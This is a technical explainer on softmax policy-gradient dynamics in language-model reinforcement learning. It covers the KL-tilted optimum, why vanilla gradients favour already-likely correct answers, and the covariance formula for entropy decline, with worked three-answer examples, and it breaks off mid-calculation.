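# Softmax policy-gradient dynamics and the covariance mechanism of entropy decline

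## What are a softmax policy, a policy gradient and the tilted optimum?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities after the model's first training. The model writes many responses, a checker or a second model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Most current methods are policy-gradient methods. They raise scores, but the trained model's answers are often much less varied than before. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) traces this loss of variety to the objective that training implicitly optimises. Some variety is lost just by dropping wrong answers, and working out how much takes a few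 definitions and one short derivation.

### Probabilities, entropy and KL divergence

The *state* s is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the *action* a is the next token. The *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The *base policy* π0 is the policy before reinforcement learning.

The last layer of the network produces one unnormalised score per token, the *logit* z(a). The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities:

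π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all actions b.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each a single token: "yes", "yep" and "no". Logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 have exponentials of about 7, 2 and 1, so the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change these probabilities. Much of the theory, including *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), starts from the case where every logit is a free parameter that training can change independently. In a language model, all the logits depend on shared weights, so treating them as free parameters is a useful idealisation.

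*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of minus log-probability:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. For the three answers, the policy's entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. It would be 1.10 nats if the three answers were equally likely, and zero if the policy always gave the same answer.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

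KL(q‖π0) = Σ q(a) log( q(a)/π0(a) ).

The divergence KL(q ‖ π0) is zero when q and π0 agree and positive otherwise. A policy that always answers "yes" has a divergence of log(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats from the base policy. Swapping the arguments makes the divergence infinite, because the base policy gives "yep" and "no" some probability and the always-yes policy gives them none.

### The policy gradient and GRPO

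A *reward* r is the number assigned to a response. Suppose a checker accepts "yes" and "yep" and rejects "no", giving rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward under the policy is 0.9. The *advantage* A(a) of an action is its expected reward minus the policy's average reward in the same state. Here the advantage is +0.1 for "yes" and "yep" and −0.9 for "no". Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities.

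A policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest. Its usefulness comes from the fact that samples suffice to estimate it. One draws an action, finds the change in the parameters θ that would raise the log-probability of that action, multiplies this change by the advantage, and averages over many draws. In symbols, for one state,

∇J = E[ A(a) ∇ log π(a) ], with a drawn from π,

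where J is expected reward. For a longer response the same product is summed over its tokens. With free logits the log-probability term is easy to write down: the derivative of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) for the action's own logit and −π(b) for every other logit. If the draw is "no", the derivatives for "yes", "yep" and "no" are −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9. Multiplying by the advantage of −0.9 gives a push of +0.63, +0.18 and −0.81. If the draw is "yes", the push is only +0.03, −0.02 and −0.01. Likely actions also turn up in more draws, which puts an extra factor of the action's own probability into the average update.

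Nobody knows the true advantages of a language model's tokens, so each method needs an estimate. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model. The method samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them, and computes for response i

Âi = (ri − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

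Every token in the response receives this number as its advantage, so a token that decided the answer gets the same credit as a comma. Averaged over many responses, tokens that more often lead to right answers get more credit, because they appear more often in high-scoring responses. The DeepSeekMath runs used 64 responses per question. GRPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

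Suppose ten answers to the example prompt are seven "yes", two "yep" and one "no". The mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +0.33 and the "no" an advantage of −3. The division matters most on lopsided prompts. If one response in 64 is right, its advantage is about +7.9 with the division and +0.98 without. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a trade-off in which dividing favours prompts whose answers vary little in correctness, while not dividing gives less weight to a rare success on a hard question. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a GRPO run for science and mathematics questions, subtracts the mean but does not divide. When all rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero. Under the convention stated in *ExTra* (2026), every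 advantage in the group is then zero too, so the prompt contributes no reward-driven update.

### The KL-penalised objective and its optimum

Training on reward alone places no value on staying near the base policy. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty:

J(q) = Σ q(a) r(a) − β KL(q‖π0).

The *KL coefficient* β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base policy. DeepSeekMath used 0.04. GRPO applies this penalty only approximately, partly because it divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. Scaling rewards by 1/σ has the same effect as replacing β with βσ, so the effective coefficient differs from prompt to prompt.

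The best policy under this objective has a closed form, and the proof takes three lines. Write each reward as β log exp(r(a)/β) and merge it with the penalty:

J(q) = −β Σ q(a) log( q(a) / (π0(a) exp(r(a)/β)) ).

The quantity π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) is not yet a distribution, so divide it by its sum Z and call the result p:

p(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(b) exp(r(b)/β).

Substituting p gives

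J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p).

The term β log Z does not depend on q. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only at q = p, so p is the unique optimum. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give this proof for language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, interprets it to mean that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from p. We call p the *tilted optimum* because it is the base policy with each probability scaled according to its reward.

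In the example, setting β = 0.417 makes exp(1/β) equal to 11. The unnormalised weights are then 0.7 × 11 = 7.7 for "yes", 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 for "yep" and 0.1 for "no". They sum to 10, so the optimum is (0.77, 0.22, 0.01). It scores 0.960 on the objective, compared with 0.900 for the base policy. A policy that always answers "yes" has a perfect reward, but the penalty lowers its score to 0.851, below the base policy.

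Dividing the optimum's probabilities for two actions makes Z cancel:

p(a)/p(b) = π0(a)/π0(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β ).

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the optimum keeps the base policy's ratio. "Yes" was 3.5 times as likely as "yep" before training and still is at the optimum, whatever the value of β. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, use this property to distinguish ordinary reinforcement learning from a method in which the model learns from its own correct answers. Under that method, even the optimum can widen the probability gap between two correct responses.

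The property holds only for responses with equal rewards. Tomihari and Sato consider an extreme case in which the reward is the base model's own log-probability. The optimum is then π0 raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalised. With β = 1 the example becomes (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), so a sharp distribution is optimal here. The tilted optimum can also have higher entropy than the base policy. If "no" and "yep" had been right and "yes" wrong, its entropy at β = 0.91 would be 1.04 nats, compared with 0.80 for the base policy.

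Responses usually run to hundreds of tokens, and the reward comes once, at the end. The derivation still holds if a and b stand for whole responses, each with a probability equal to the product of its token probabilities. Practical penalties work token by token, but Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, prove that this leads to the same tilted distribution over finished outputs, provided the total reward depends only on the final output.

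### Right-or-wrong rewards as β goes to 0

When correct responses get reward 1 and wrong ones get 0, tilting multiplies the probability of each correct response by exp(1/β), leaves the probabilities of wrong responses unchanged, and then renormalises. As β approaches 0, exp(1/β) grows without limit and the total probability of wrong responses approaches 0.

| β | "yes" | "yep" | "no" | Entropy (nats) |
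|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.747 | 0.213 | 0.039 | 0.67 |
| 0.417 | 0.770 | 0.220 | 0.010 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.777 | 0.222 | 0.001 | 0.54 |
| limit β → 0 | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.53 |

As β goes to 0, the tilted optimum approaches the base policy restricted to correct responses, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Kruszewski and colleagues prove this convergence and use the restricted policy as an explicit training target for theorem proving. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) derives the same limit starting from the model's current policy instead of the original one, and stresses that at any β above 0 the optimum still gives wrong responses some probability, which depends on both β and the base model. By Dymetman's formula, a target of 90% correct answers needs a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and about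 0.45 if it is right half the time.

By Bayes' rule, the restricted policy's probability for the next token a is π0(a|s) times the probability that the base policy reaches a correct answer after writing a, renormalised over all tokens. If "yes", "yep" and "no" were the opening tokens of longer answers that succeed 50%, 50% and 25% of the time, the restricted policy would open with them with probabilities 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05. Openings that succeed equally often, such as "yes" and "yep" here, keep the ratio they had under the base policy.

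Many reasoning runs now set β to zero, which removes the penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the methods and models trained without it, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large gains. The reasons for dropping it vary. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that with β = 0.001, the penalty pulled the model back towards its reference policy in the second stage of training, while scores on AIME24, a competition mathematics test, stalled. Aryabhata 2 dropped the penalty because two copies of the model would not fit in the memory of two GPUs. *AGPO* (2026) compared β values of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001, which scored 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% on the MATH benchmark. It kept zero, even though performance fell noticeably when runs without the penalty went on for hundreds of steps.

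At exactly β = 0 the objective is expected reward alone, and it no longer has a single optimum. Always "yes", always "yep" and the 0.778/0.222 mixture all earn a reward of 1. Dymetman points out that the objective is completely flat across this set. So the sensible yardstick for a β = 0 run is the limit of the optima as β goes to 0, and there is an argument for it that does not lean on the penalty. If the base policy is right with probability C, then for any policy q that is always right

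KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖restricted policy) + log(1/C).

The restricted policy therefore reaches full correctness with the smallest possible departure from the base model. In the example, that departure is 0.105 nats, compared with 0.357 for always answering "yes". A run with β = 0 isn't trained to preserve the base model's ratios, so the limit measures how much concentration the reward itself required but doesn't predict where the run will end.

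### Where training stops

A derivation of the optimum does not describe the path training takes. Training starts at the base policy and takes a finite number of small steps, each computed from the current policy, until the engineers stop it or the updates become too small to matter. Agarwal and colleagues show that training can fall short of the optimum even with free logits and exact gradients. The reward-maximising policy puts zero probability on bad actions, which a softmax can do only with infinitely large logit differences, so a run can approach it but never reach it. Gradients can also become vanishingly small at a policy that is nearly deterministic and still wrong. At β = 0 with right-or-wrong rewards, any policy that is always correct is a stationary point, and the path determines which one the run approaches.

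Dymetman distinguishes two reasons why training may not reach the tilted optimum in practice. The network may be unable to represent it, in which case the best reachable policy can look quite different. Or the network can represent it, but gradient ascent fails to get there. In a toy model of three-token sequences, he finds that the policy collapses onto few answers when β is small, even with exact gradients. Nicolicioiu and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's tendency to concentrate on fewer answers to optimisation, not to the optimum, and add that teams rarely train models to convergence.

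A mismatch can also come from the reward definition rather than the dynamics. In earlier work, a model trained with a plain policy gradient and a KL penalty on a two-dimensional task missed some of the clusters in its target, a weighted mixture of 25 clusters. Deleu and colleagues found that the reward had been defined in a way that gave the objective a different optimum from the intended one. When they corrected the reward and drew samples from outside the current policy, to match the rival method, the same algorithm recovered the target.

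Comparing a trained policy with the optimum also requires matching their expected rewards, because a policy that is right more often usually has less entropy for that reason alone. *Excess concentration* is the entropy of the tilted distribution with the same expected reward, minus the entropy of the trained policy. Suppose training on the example ends at 0.95 for "yes", 0.04 for "yep" and 0.01 for "no". The expected reward is 0.99 and the entropy is 0.22 nats. The tilted distribution with a reward of 0.99 is the β = 0.417 row of the table, and its entropy is 0.58 nats. The excess concentration is 0.36 nats, all of it from how the policy splits probability between two correct answers with the same reward.

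## Why does a policy gradient push harder on actions that are already likely?

Plain gradient ascent on expected reward, called the *vanilla policy gradient*, drifts towards policies like the one in the last example, which put nearly all its probability on one of two equally good answers. This happens because the update for each action is multiplied by that action's probability.

### The exact update for free logits

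Suppose the prompt asks for 3 + 4, and the base policy answers "7" with probability 0.6, "seven" with probability 0.1 and "8" with probability 0.3. The checker accepts the first two, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The expected reward J is 0.7, so the advantages are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.7.

Raising one logit slightly raises that action's probability and lowers all the others. The derivative of the softmax with respect to z(a) is π(a)(1 − π(a)) for the action's own probability and −π(a)π(b) for that of any other action b. Expected reward is Σ π(b) r(b), so

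∂J/∂z(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a) (r(a) − J) = π(a) A(a).

With very small steps, each logit then moves at the rate

dz(a)/dt = π(a) A(a),

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, build their analysis of the one-state case on this formula. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, read it as follows: an action's advantage decides which way its logit moves, and its probability scales the speed. In the example the rates are +0.18 for "7", +0.03 for "seven" and −0.21 for "8". The two right answers have the same advantage, and "7" gets six times the push because it is six times as likely.

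Part of the extra push comes from sampling, since the model writes "7" six times as often as "seven". The rest comes from the softmax. When the model writes the wrong answer "8", the update lowers that logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, by 0.42 for "7" and 0.07 for "seven". Penalizing a wrong answer therefore favours whichever right answer is already more likely. The model writes "8" in 30% of draws, so wrong answers push "7" up at a rate of 0.126, about two thirds of its total.

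*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), which studies the loss of variety under GRPO, plots the expected gradient as p(1 − p), where p is a token's probability. This is exact when the token is the only correct one, because its advantage is then 1 − p. When several correct tokens share one advantage, the gradient is proportional to p. The difference matters for likely tokens, because p(1 − p) is the same at 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the exact gradient under a shared advantage is larger for the token at 0.6.

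GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this does not remove the factor. In a large group of responses to the example prompt, the standard deviation is about 0.46, so the division multiplies all three rates by about 2.2 and the policy follows the same path faster.

In longer responses, the push on a token also depends on how likely the model is to reach that point in the response. Agarwal and colleagues derive the gradient for problems with many states, where each logit's rate of change is also multiplied by how often the policy visits the state. For a language model, a state is a prefix. If every prefix had its own independent logits, the push on a token would be its advantage times the probability of writing the prefix and then that token. Suppose the model opens 90% of its solutions one way and 1% another way, and then faces an identical choice between two next tokens.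 The push at that choice would be 90 times weaker after the rare opening. Real models share weights across prefixes, so what they learn after the common opening can carry over to the rare one.

### When the likelier of two equal answers pulls ahead

The logarithm of π(1)/π(2) is z(1) − z(2), because the softmax's normalising sum cancels. If two actions have the same reward, they have the same advantage A, and

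d/dt log( π(1)/π(2) ) = (π(1) − π(2)) A.

In the example, the log-ratio grows by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 per unit of time in favour of "7". This widens the gap in probability, which makes the log-ratio grow faster for as long as A stays the same. If two right answers start with equal probability, their probabilities stay equal.

"The rich get richer" holds only while A is positive. Suppose instead that the answers at 0.6 and 0.1 were both wrong and the answer at 0.3 was right. The wrong answers would each have an advantage of −0.3, and their logit rates would be −0.18 and −0.03. The likelier wrong answer's logit falls faster, so the gap between them narrows. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, their probability ratio has fallen from 6 to about 1.4. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds the same difference between correct and incorrect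 answers for whole responses. Correct responses with a high probability under the base model are more likely to gain probability, and they gain disproportionately more, while the distribution over incorrect responses flattens.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, found a change of variable that makes both cases easy to follow. Instead of the logit, they track its *reciprocal coordinate*, v(a) = exp(−z(a)). Its rate of change is

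dv(a)/dt = −v(a) π(a) A(a) = −A(a)/S, with S = Σ exp(z(b)).

The action's own probability has dropped out. Two actions with equal rewards have reciprocal coordinates that move in step, so v(2) − v(1) keeps its starting value D for the whole of training, and the ratio of their probabilities is

π(1)/π(2) = v(2)/v(1) = 1 + D/v(1).

For the best actions, v(1) shrinks and the ratio keeps rising. For actions with below-average reward, v(1) grows and the ratio falls towards 1. A pair of answers that earn partial credit can go through both stages. While the policy is poor, their reward is above its average, so the ratio rises. Once the policy's average reward passes theirs, the ratio starts to fall.

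Barzdukas and colleagues believe their result on equally good actions is new, which is a little surprising for such a well-known formula. They point out that earlier theoretical work mostly studied whether expected reward converges, and a policy that splits its probability between two best actions gets the same expected reward as one that always picks one of them. Mei and colleagues, for instance, present their main argument for the case of a single best action.

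When rewards differ, the log-ratio changes at the rate π(1)A(1) − π(2)A(2), so a likely action can gain probability relative to a better one. Suppose "7" earns 0.9 and "seven" earns 1, perhaps because the prompt asked for words. Expected reward is 0.64, so the advantages are 0.26 and 0.36, and the logit rates are 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.156 and 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036. At first, "7" therefore becomes more likely relative to "seven", even though it earns less. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, the policy still eventually reaches the optimal expected reward, though this can take a very long time.

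### The natural policy gradient and the tilted path

The *natural policy gradient* removes the probability factor. It measures a step by how much the step changes the distribution, whereas the vanilla gradient measures it by how far the logits move. In practice this means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for a softmax has the entries π(a)(1 − π(a)) on the diagonal and −π(a)π(b) elsewhere. These are the same numbers as the derivatives of the softmax above. The vanilla gradient is therefore the Fisher matrix times the vector of rewards, and the inverse cancels it. What remains is the reward vector, up to a constant added to every logit, which leaves the probabilities alone. Choosing the constant to be −J gives

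dz(a)/dt = A(a).

"7" and "seven" now get the same push of 0.3, and their ratio stays at 6. For any two actions, the log-ratio changes at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, whatever their probabilities. In the variant where "seven" earns 1 and "7" earns 0.9, "seven" therefore gains on "7" from the start.

Written in probabilities, the natural gradient becomes

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) A(a).

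This is the *replicator equation* of evolutionary game theory, where π(a) is the share of a population that plays strategy a, and the share grows or shrinks according to how the strategy's payoff compares with the average. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, set this beside the corresponding equation for the vanilla gradient:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) ( π(a) A(a) − Σ π(b)² A(b) ).

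The sum is 0.048 in the example. Under the vanilla gradient, "7" gains probability at a rate of 0.079, while "8" loses it at 0.077 and "seven" at 0.002. The rarer right answer therefore loses probability from the first step, even though its advantage is positive and its logit is rising. This happens because the logit of "7" rises faster and the softmax normalises the probabilities to sum to one. Under the replicator equation, "seven" would gain probability at a rate of 0.03.

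The natural gradient's path has a simple form. Adding t · r(a) to each starting logit gives

π_t(a) = π0(a) exp(t · r(a)) / Z.

This is the tilted optimum with β = 1/t. A run that follows the natural gradient with no KL penalty in its objective and stops at time t ends on the policy that would be optimal under a KL penalty of strength 1/t. The result also holds for finite steps. Agarwal and colleagues show that one natural-gradient step multiplies each probability by exp(ηA(a)) and renormalises, where η is the step size. In a one-state problem with fixed rewards, n such steps give exactly the tilted distribution with β = 1/(nη).

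The same holds for whole responses if every prefix has its own free logits and the reward comes at the end. A token's advantage is how much it changes the policy's expected final reward. Over a response, these changes telescope to the response's reward minus the average reward at the prompt, which is the response's own advantage. The response's log-probability therefore grows at a rate equal to its advantage, and the distribution over responses also moves along the tilted family.

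Computing the inverse Fisher matrix takes a lot of computation for a large network. Hennes and colleagues get part of the way to the natural gradient with what they describe as a one-line change to the policy gradient, which skips the derivative of the softmax and pushes the logits directly by the advantages. They prove that this applies the natural gradient at the softmax output and the ordinary gradient in the rest of the network. However, their replicator update is noisier than the vanilla one. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) compares the two when the learner sees only the action it sampled. An unbiased estimate must then divide by the probability of that action. The factor π(a) cancels this division in the vanilla update, but the replicator update lacks that factor, so an action with probability 0.001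 would produce an update a thousand times its advantage on the rare occasions when it was sampled.

### The three-answer example, followed to the end

From the base policy (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the natural gradient reaches 99% expected reward at t ≈ 3.7 and the vanilla gradient at t ≈ 55. Because their speeds differ so much, the table compares them at equal expected reward.

| Expected reward | β of the tilted policy | Tilted: "7" to "seven" | Tilted: entropy (nats) | Vanilla: "7" to "seven" | Vanilla: entropy (nats) |
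|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (start) | – | 6 | 0.90 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 6 | 0.69 | 10.7 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.27 | 6 | 0.46 | 33 | 0.19 |
| 0.999 | 0.17 | 6 | 0.42 | 103 | 0.06 |

At 99% accuracy, the tilted policy is (0.849, 0.141, 0.010) and the vanilla policy is about (0.961, 0.029, 0.010). Both give "8" the same probability, so their entropy difference of 0.275 nats comes entirely from how they divide the rest between two answers that the checker scores the same. The probability of "seven" has risen from 0.1 to 0.141 on the tilted path and fallen to 0.029 on the vanilla one.

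The vanilla column follows from a closed form. Let C be the combined probability of the two right answers and u = log(C/(1 − C)) the log-odds of a rewarded answer. Let R be the ratio of the two right answers, and T = (R − 1)/(R + 1), which is the gap between them as a fraction of C. The log-ratio formula becomes

d(ln R)/dt = C(1 − C) T,

and differentiating u along the same path gives

du/dt = C(1 − C) (3 + T²)/2.

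Dividing one by the other removes both time and the factor C(1 − C). Since dT/d(ln R) = (1 − T²)/2, the result is

du/dT = (3 + T²) / ( T(1 − T²) ) = 3/T + 4T/(1 − T²),

which integrates to

u − 3 ln T + 2 ln(1 − T²) = constant.

At the start R = 6, T = 5/7 and u = 0.847, so the constant is 0.429. Taking exponentials and writing T in terms of R turns this into a formula that a pocket calculator can handle:

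C/(1 − C) = 0.096 × (R − 1)³ (R + 1) / R².

At R = 6 the right-hand side is 2.33, which is the odds at 70% expected reward (0.7/0.3). At 99% expected reward the odds are 99, and R is about 33.1. For large R the right-hand side is close to 0.096 R², so the ratio between the two right answers grows roughly as the square root of the odds of being right, or about tenfold for every hundredfold increase in the odds.

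The damage depends on the starting gap. From a base policy of (0.36, 0.34, 0.30), the same equation, with the constant for that policy, shows the ratio rising only from 1.06 to 1.22 by the time expected reward reaches 99%. When R is near 1, T grows only with the cube root of the odds, so answers that start nearly level stay nearly level throughout any practical run.

In the limit, the policy puts all its probability on one answer, however small that answer's initial lead. As C approaches 1, u grows without bound, so the left-hand side of the conserved expression can stay constant only if 1 − T² goes to 0. R then goes to infinity. The tilted policy, by contrast, settles at (6/7, 1/7, 0), with an entropy of 0.41 nats.

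Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether several equally good actions can keep a share of the probability in the limit. With exact gradients and any number of actions, the best actions can share it only if they are exactly tied for likeliest among the best actions at the start. The logit rates π(a)A(a) sum to zero, so the sum of all logits never changes. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every worse-than-best action vanishes, and the logits of those actions go to minus infinity. The logit of at least one best action must then go to plus infinity, so its reciprocal coordinate goes to 0. The differences between the best actions' reciprocal coordinates stay constant, so only the smallest coordinate can reach 0, and it belongs to the best action that was likeliest at the start. The other best actions' coordinates settle at positive values, so their probabilities relative to that action's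 fall to zero.

The closed form and this limit are a calculation made here, under exact gradients and free logits. A language model has neither.

### Signs of the same drift in trained models

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* comes closest to reproducing the example. It reports 300-step GRPO runs in a controlled setting with three correct tokens, three starting distributions and five random seeds. The log-ratio between the dominant correct token and the minority ones rose steadily, while the total probability of a correct token stayed high. This collapse was faster and varied less between seeds when the starting distribution was more skewed, as expected from the equation above. But the setting is close to the theory's assumptions, so agreement there is weak evidence that a full language model behaves the same way.

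An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues tests this on a real but small model, though they designed it for another purpose. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct to imitate a mixture of three characters that answer multiple-choice questions labelled with a year. Cutoff-2024, Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 each answer questions up to the year in their name and refuse later ones. These characters made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training transcripts, respectively. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, which Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 both answer. These two are equally good actions with a starting ratio of about 3 to 1.

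A path that preserves the ratio can't take Cutoff-2025 above 75%, even if Cutoff-2024 disappears. The measured share after training was 81%, slightly above that limit, while the vanilla calculation, started from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, gives about 96% by the time 99% of answers are right. This small excess is uncertain because the starting ratio may have differed from the one in the transcripts. Barzdukas and colleagues also describe decoding greedily during evaluation (always taking the most likely token), which exaggerates any lead. The strength of the amplification also depends on how the remaining 19% divides between the other two characters.

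*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a larger shift of the same kind, which it calls "winner-take-all". The Qwen2.5-Math models can solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. During reinforcement learning, the share of solutions that used code fell steadily, and ordinary language dominated by the end. The probability factor could explain this shift, but so could accuracy. Ordinary-language reasoning was more accurate on the training problems at the outset, so the natural gradient would have shifted the model in the same direction. Separating the two explanations would require problems on which both styles succeed equally often.

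*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studies a model that learns to find paths through a graph. It measures loss of variety by the KL divergence from a uniform choice among the correct next steps to the model's own distribution. The paper proves that without a KL penalty in training, the expected divergence never falls from one update to the next, and the loss of variety continues after the model reaches 100% accuracy on its training set. The exact gradient is zero when the policy is always correct, so any drift after that point must come from the randomness of the sampled updates.

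## Why does entropy fall when likely actions are also the better ones?

To first order, an update changes the policy's entropy by minus the covariance, under the current policy, between each action's log-probability and the change in its logit. If the update raises the logits of likely actions and lowers those of unlikely ones, entropy falls. Jiacai Liu derived this in 2025 in *How does RL policy entropy converge during iteration*, a post on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted Liu's proof for language models, restated the result for the natural policy gradient and added one for the vanilla gradient.

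### The change in entropy as a covariance

Suppose an update changes each logit z(a) by a small amount Δz(a). By the softmax derivatives given earlier, the probability of a changes by

Δπ(a) ≈ π(a) (Δz(a) − m), with m = Σ π(b) Δz(b).

Here m is the average logit change under the policy, so an action gains probability only if its logit change exceeds m.

Entropy is −Σ π(a) log π(a), and π(a) appears in it twice. Changing both gives

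ΔH ≈ −Σ Δπ(a) log π(a) − Σ π(a) · Δπ(a)/π(a).

The last sum is just the total change in probability, which is zero. Putting the first equation into what remains gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) log π(a) (Δz(a) − m) = −Cov(log π, Δz).

It helps to measure log-probability from its own average. That average is −H, so define L(a) = log π(a) + H. It is positive for actions that are likelier than is typical under the policy, negative for the rest, and it averages to zero. The covariance then becomes a single sum:

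ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) L(a) Δz(a).

Cui and colleagues state this result for free logits, but the proof requires only the softmax and a small step. The result therefore also holds for a network with shared weights, with whatever logit changes the new weights produce. The free-logit assumption becomes necessary at the next stage, when we replace Δz with a formula for the update.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same result in a way that explains the sign of the entropy change. Entropy is the expected value of −log π, so its gradient is a policy gradient with −log π in place of the reward. The change in entropy is the learning rate times the inner product of this gradient and the reward policy gradient. When the likely actions are also the ones with higher reward, the inner product is negative and entropy falls.

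### The two updates, worked on three answers

With free logits, the vanilla gradient changes each logit by ηπ(a)A(a) and the natural gradient changes it by ηA(a), where η is the step size. Therefore

vanilla: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, π·A) = −η Σ π(a)² L(a) A(a)

natural: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A) = −η Σ π(a) L(a) A(a).

The base policy assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "yes", 0.2 to "yep" and 0.1 to "no", so its entropy is 0.80 nats. The values of L are 0.445, −0.808 and −1.501. If the checker accepts only "yes", the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. The three terms of the vanilla sum are 0.065, 0.023 and 0.011, so the predicted fall in entropy is 0.099η. An actual step with η = 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.0099 nats, which matches. The table repeats the calculation with each answer in turn as the only correct one.

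| Only right answer | Vanilla logit changes (÷ η) | Vanilla entropy change | Natural logit changes (÷ η) | Natural entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" (0.7) | +0.21, −0.14, −0.07 | −0.099η | +0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | −0.312η |
| "yep" (0.2) | −0.14, +0.16, −0.02 | +0.066η | −0.2, +0.8, −0.2 | +0.162η |
| "no" (0.1) | −0.07, −0.02, +0.09 | +0.032η | −0.1, −0.1, +0.9 | +0.150η |

In the first row, every term lowers entropy. The update raises the logit of a likely answer, where L is positive, and lowers the logits of two unlikely ones, where L is negative. In the third row, the update raises the logit of an answer whose L is strongly negative and lowers the logit of the most likely answer. Both changes flatten the distribution, which raises entropy. Lowering the logit of "yep" slightly reduces entropy.

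The vanilla rise in the third row is less than a quarter of the natural one because the vanilla gradient carries the extra factor π(a). The rewarded answer has probability 0.1, so its logit moves by 0.09 instead of 0.9, and its contribution to the rise shrinks from 0.135η to 0.0135η. Most of the vanilla rise comes from the penalty on "yes". The gap widens as the right answer gets rarer. With probabilities of 0.777, 0.222 and 0.001 and only the last answer right, entropy rises at 0.0064η under the natural gradient and at 0.00013η under the vanilla one, a factor of about 49. When the most likely answer is the right one, the two rates differ by a factor of only 2.9. Rewarding a rare right answer could in principle restore some variety, but it restores very little under the vanilla gradient.

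### When is the covariance positive?

Each entropy column in the table sums to zero because a checker that accepted all three answers would give every answer an advantage of zero. So if each answer were correct equally often across many prompts with this base distribution, entropy would not change on average. Entropy falls when the rewards favour answers that are already likely.

For right-or-wrong rewards the natural-gradient covariance has a simple form. If C is the probability of a right answer, then

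Cov(log π, A) = C(1 − C) × (average log π among right answers − average log π among wrong answers),

where the policy's own probabilities weight each average. The comparison is between individual answers, so a model can be wrong most of the time and still lose entropy. Suppose a prompt has one right answer with probability 0.1 and ninety wrong answers with probability 0.01 each. The model fails nine times in ten, but its right answer is ten times likelier than any wrong one. The covariance is 0.09 × 2.30 = 0.207, so training on this hard prompt makes the model more concentrated from the first step.

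Cui and colleagues and Petrenko and colleagues both connect the positive covariance to calibration. A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives probability 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Suppose, then, that across many prompts with the base distribution above, "yes" is the right answer in 70% of them, "yep" in 20% and "no" in 10%. The average entropy change under the natural gradient is

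0.7 × (−0.312η) + 0.2 × 0.162η + 0.1 × 0.150η = −0.171η,

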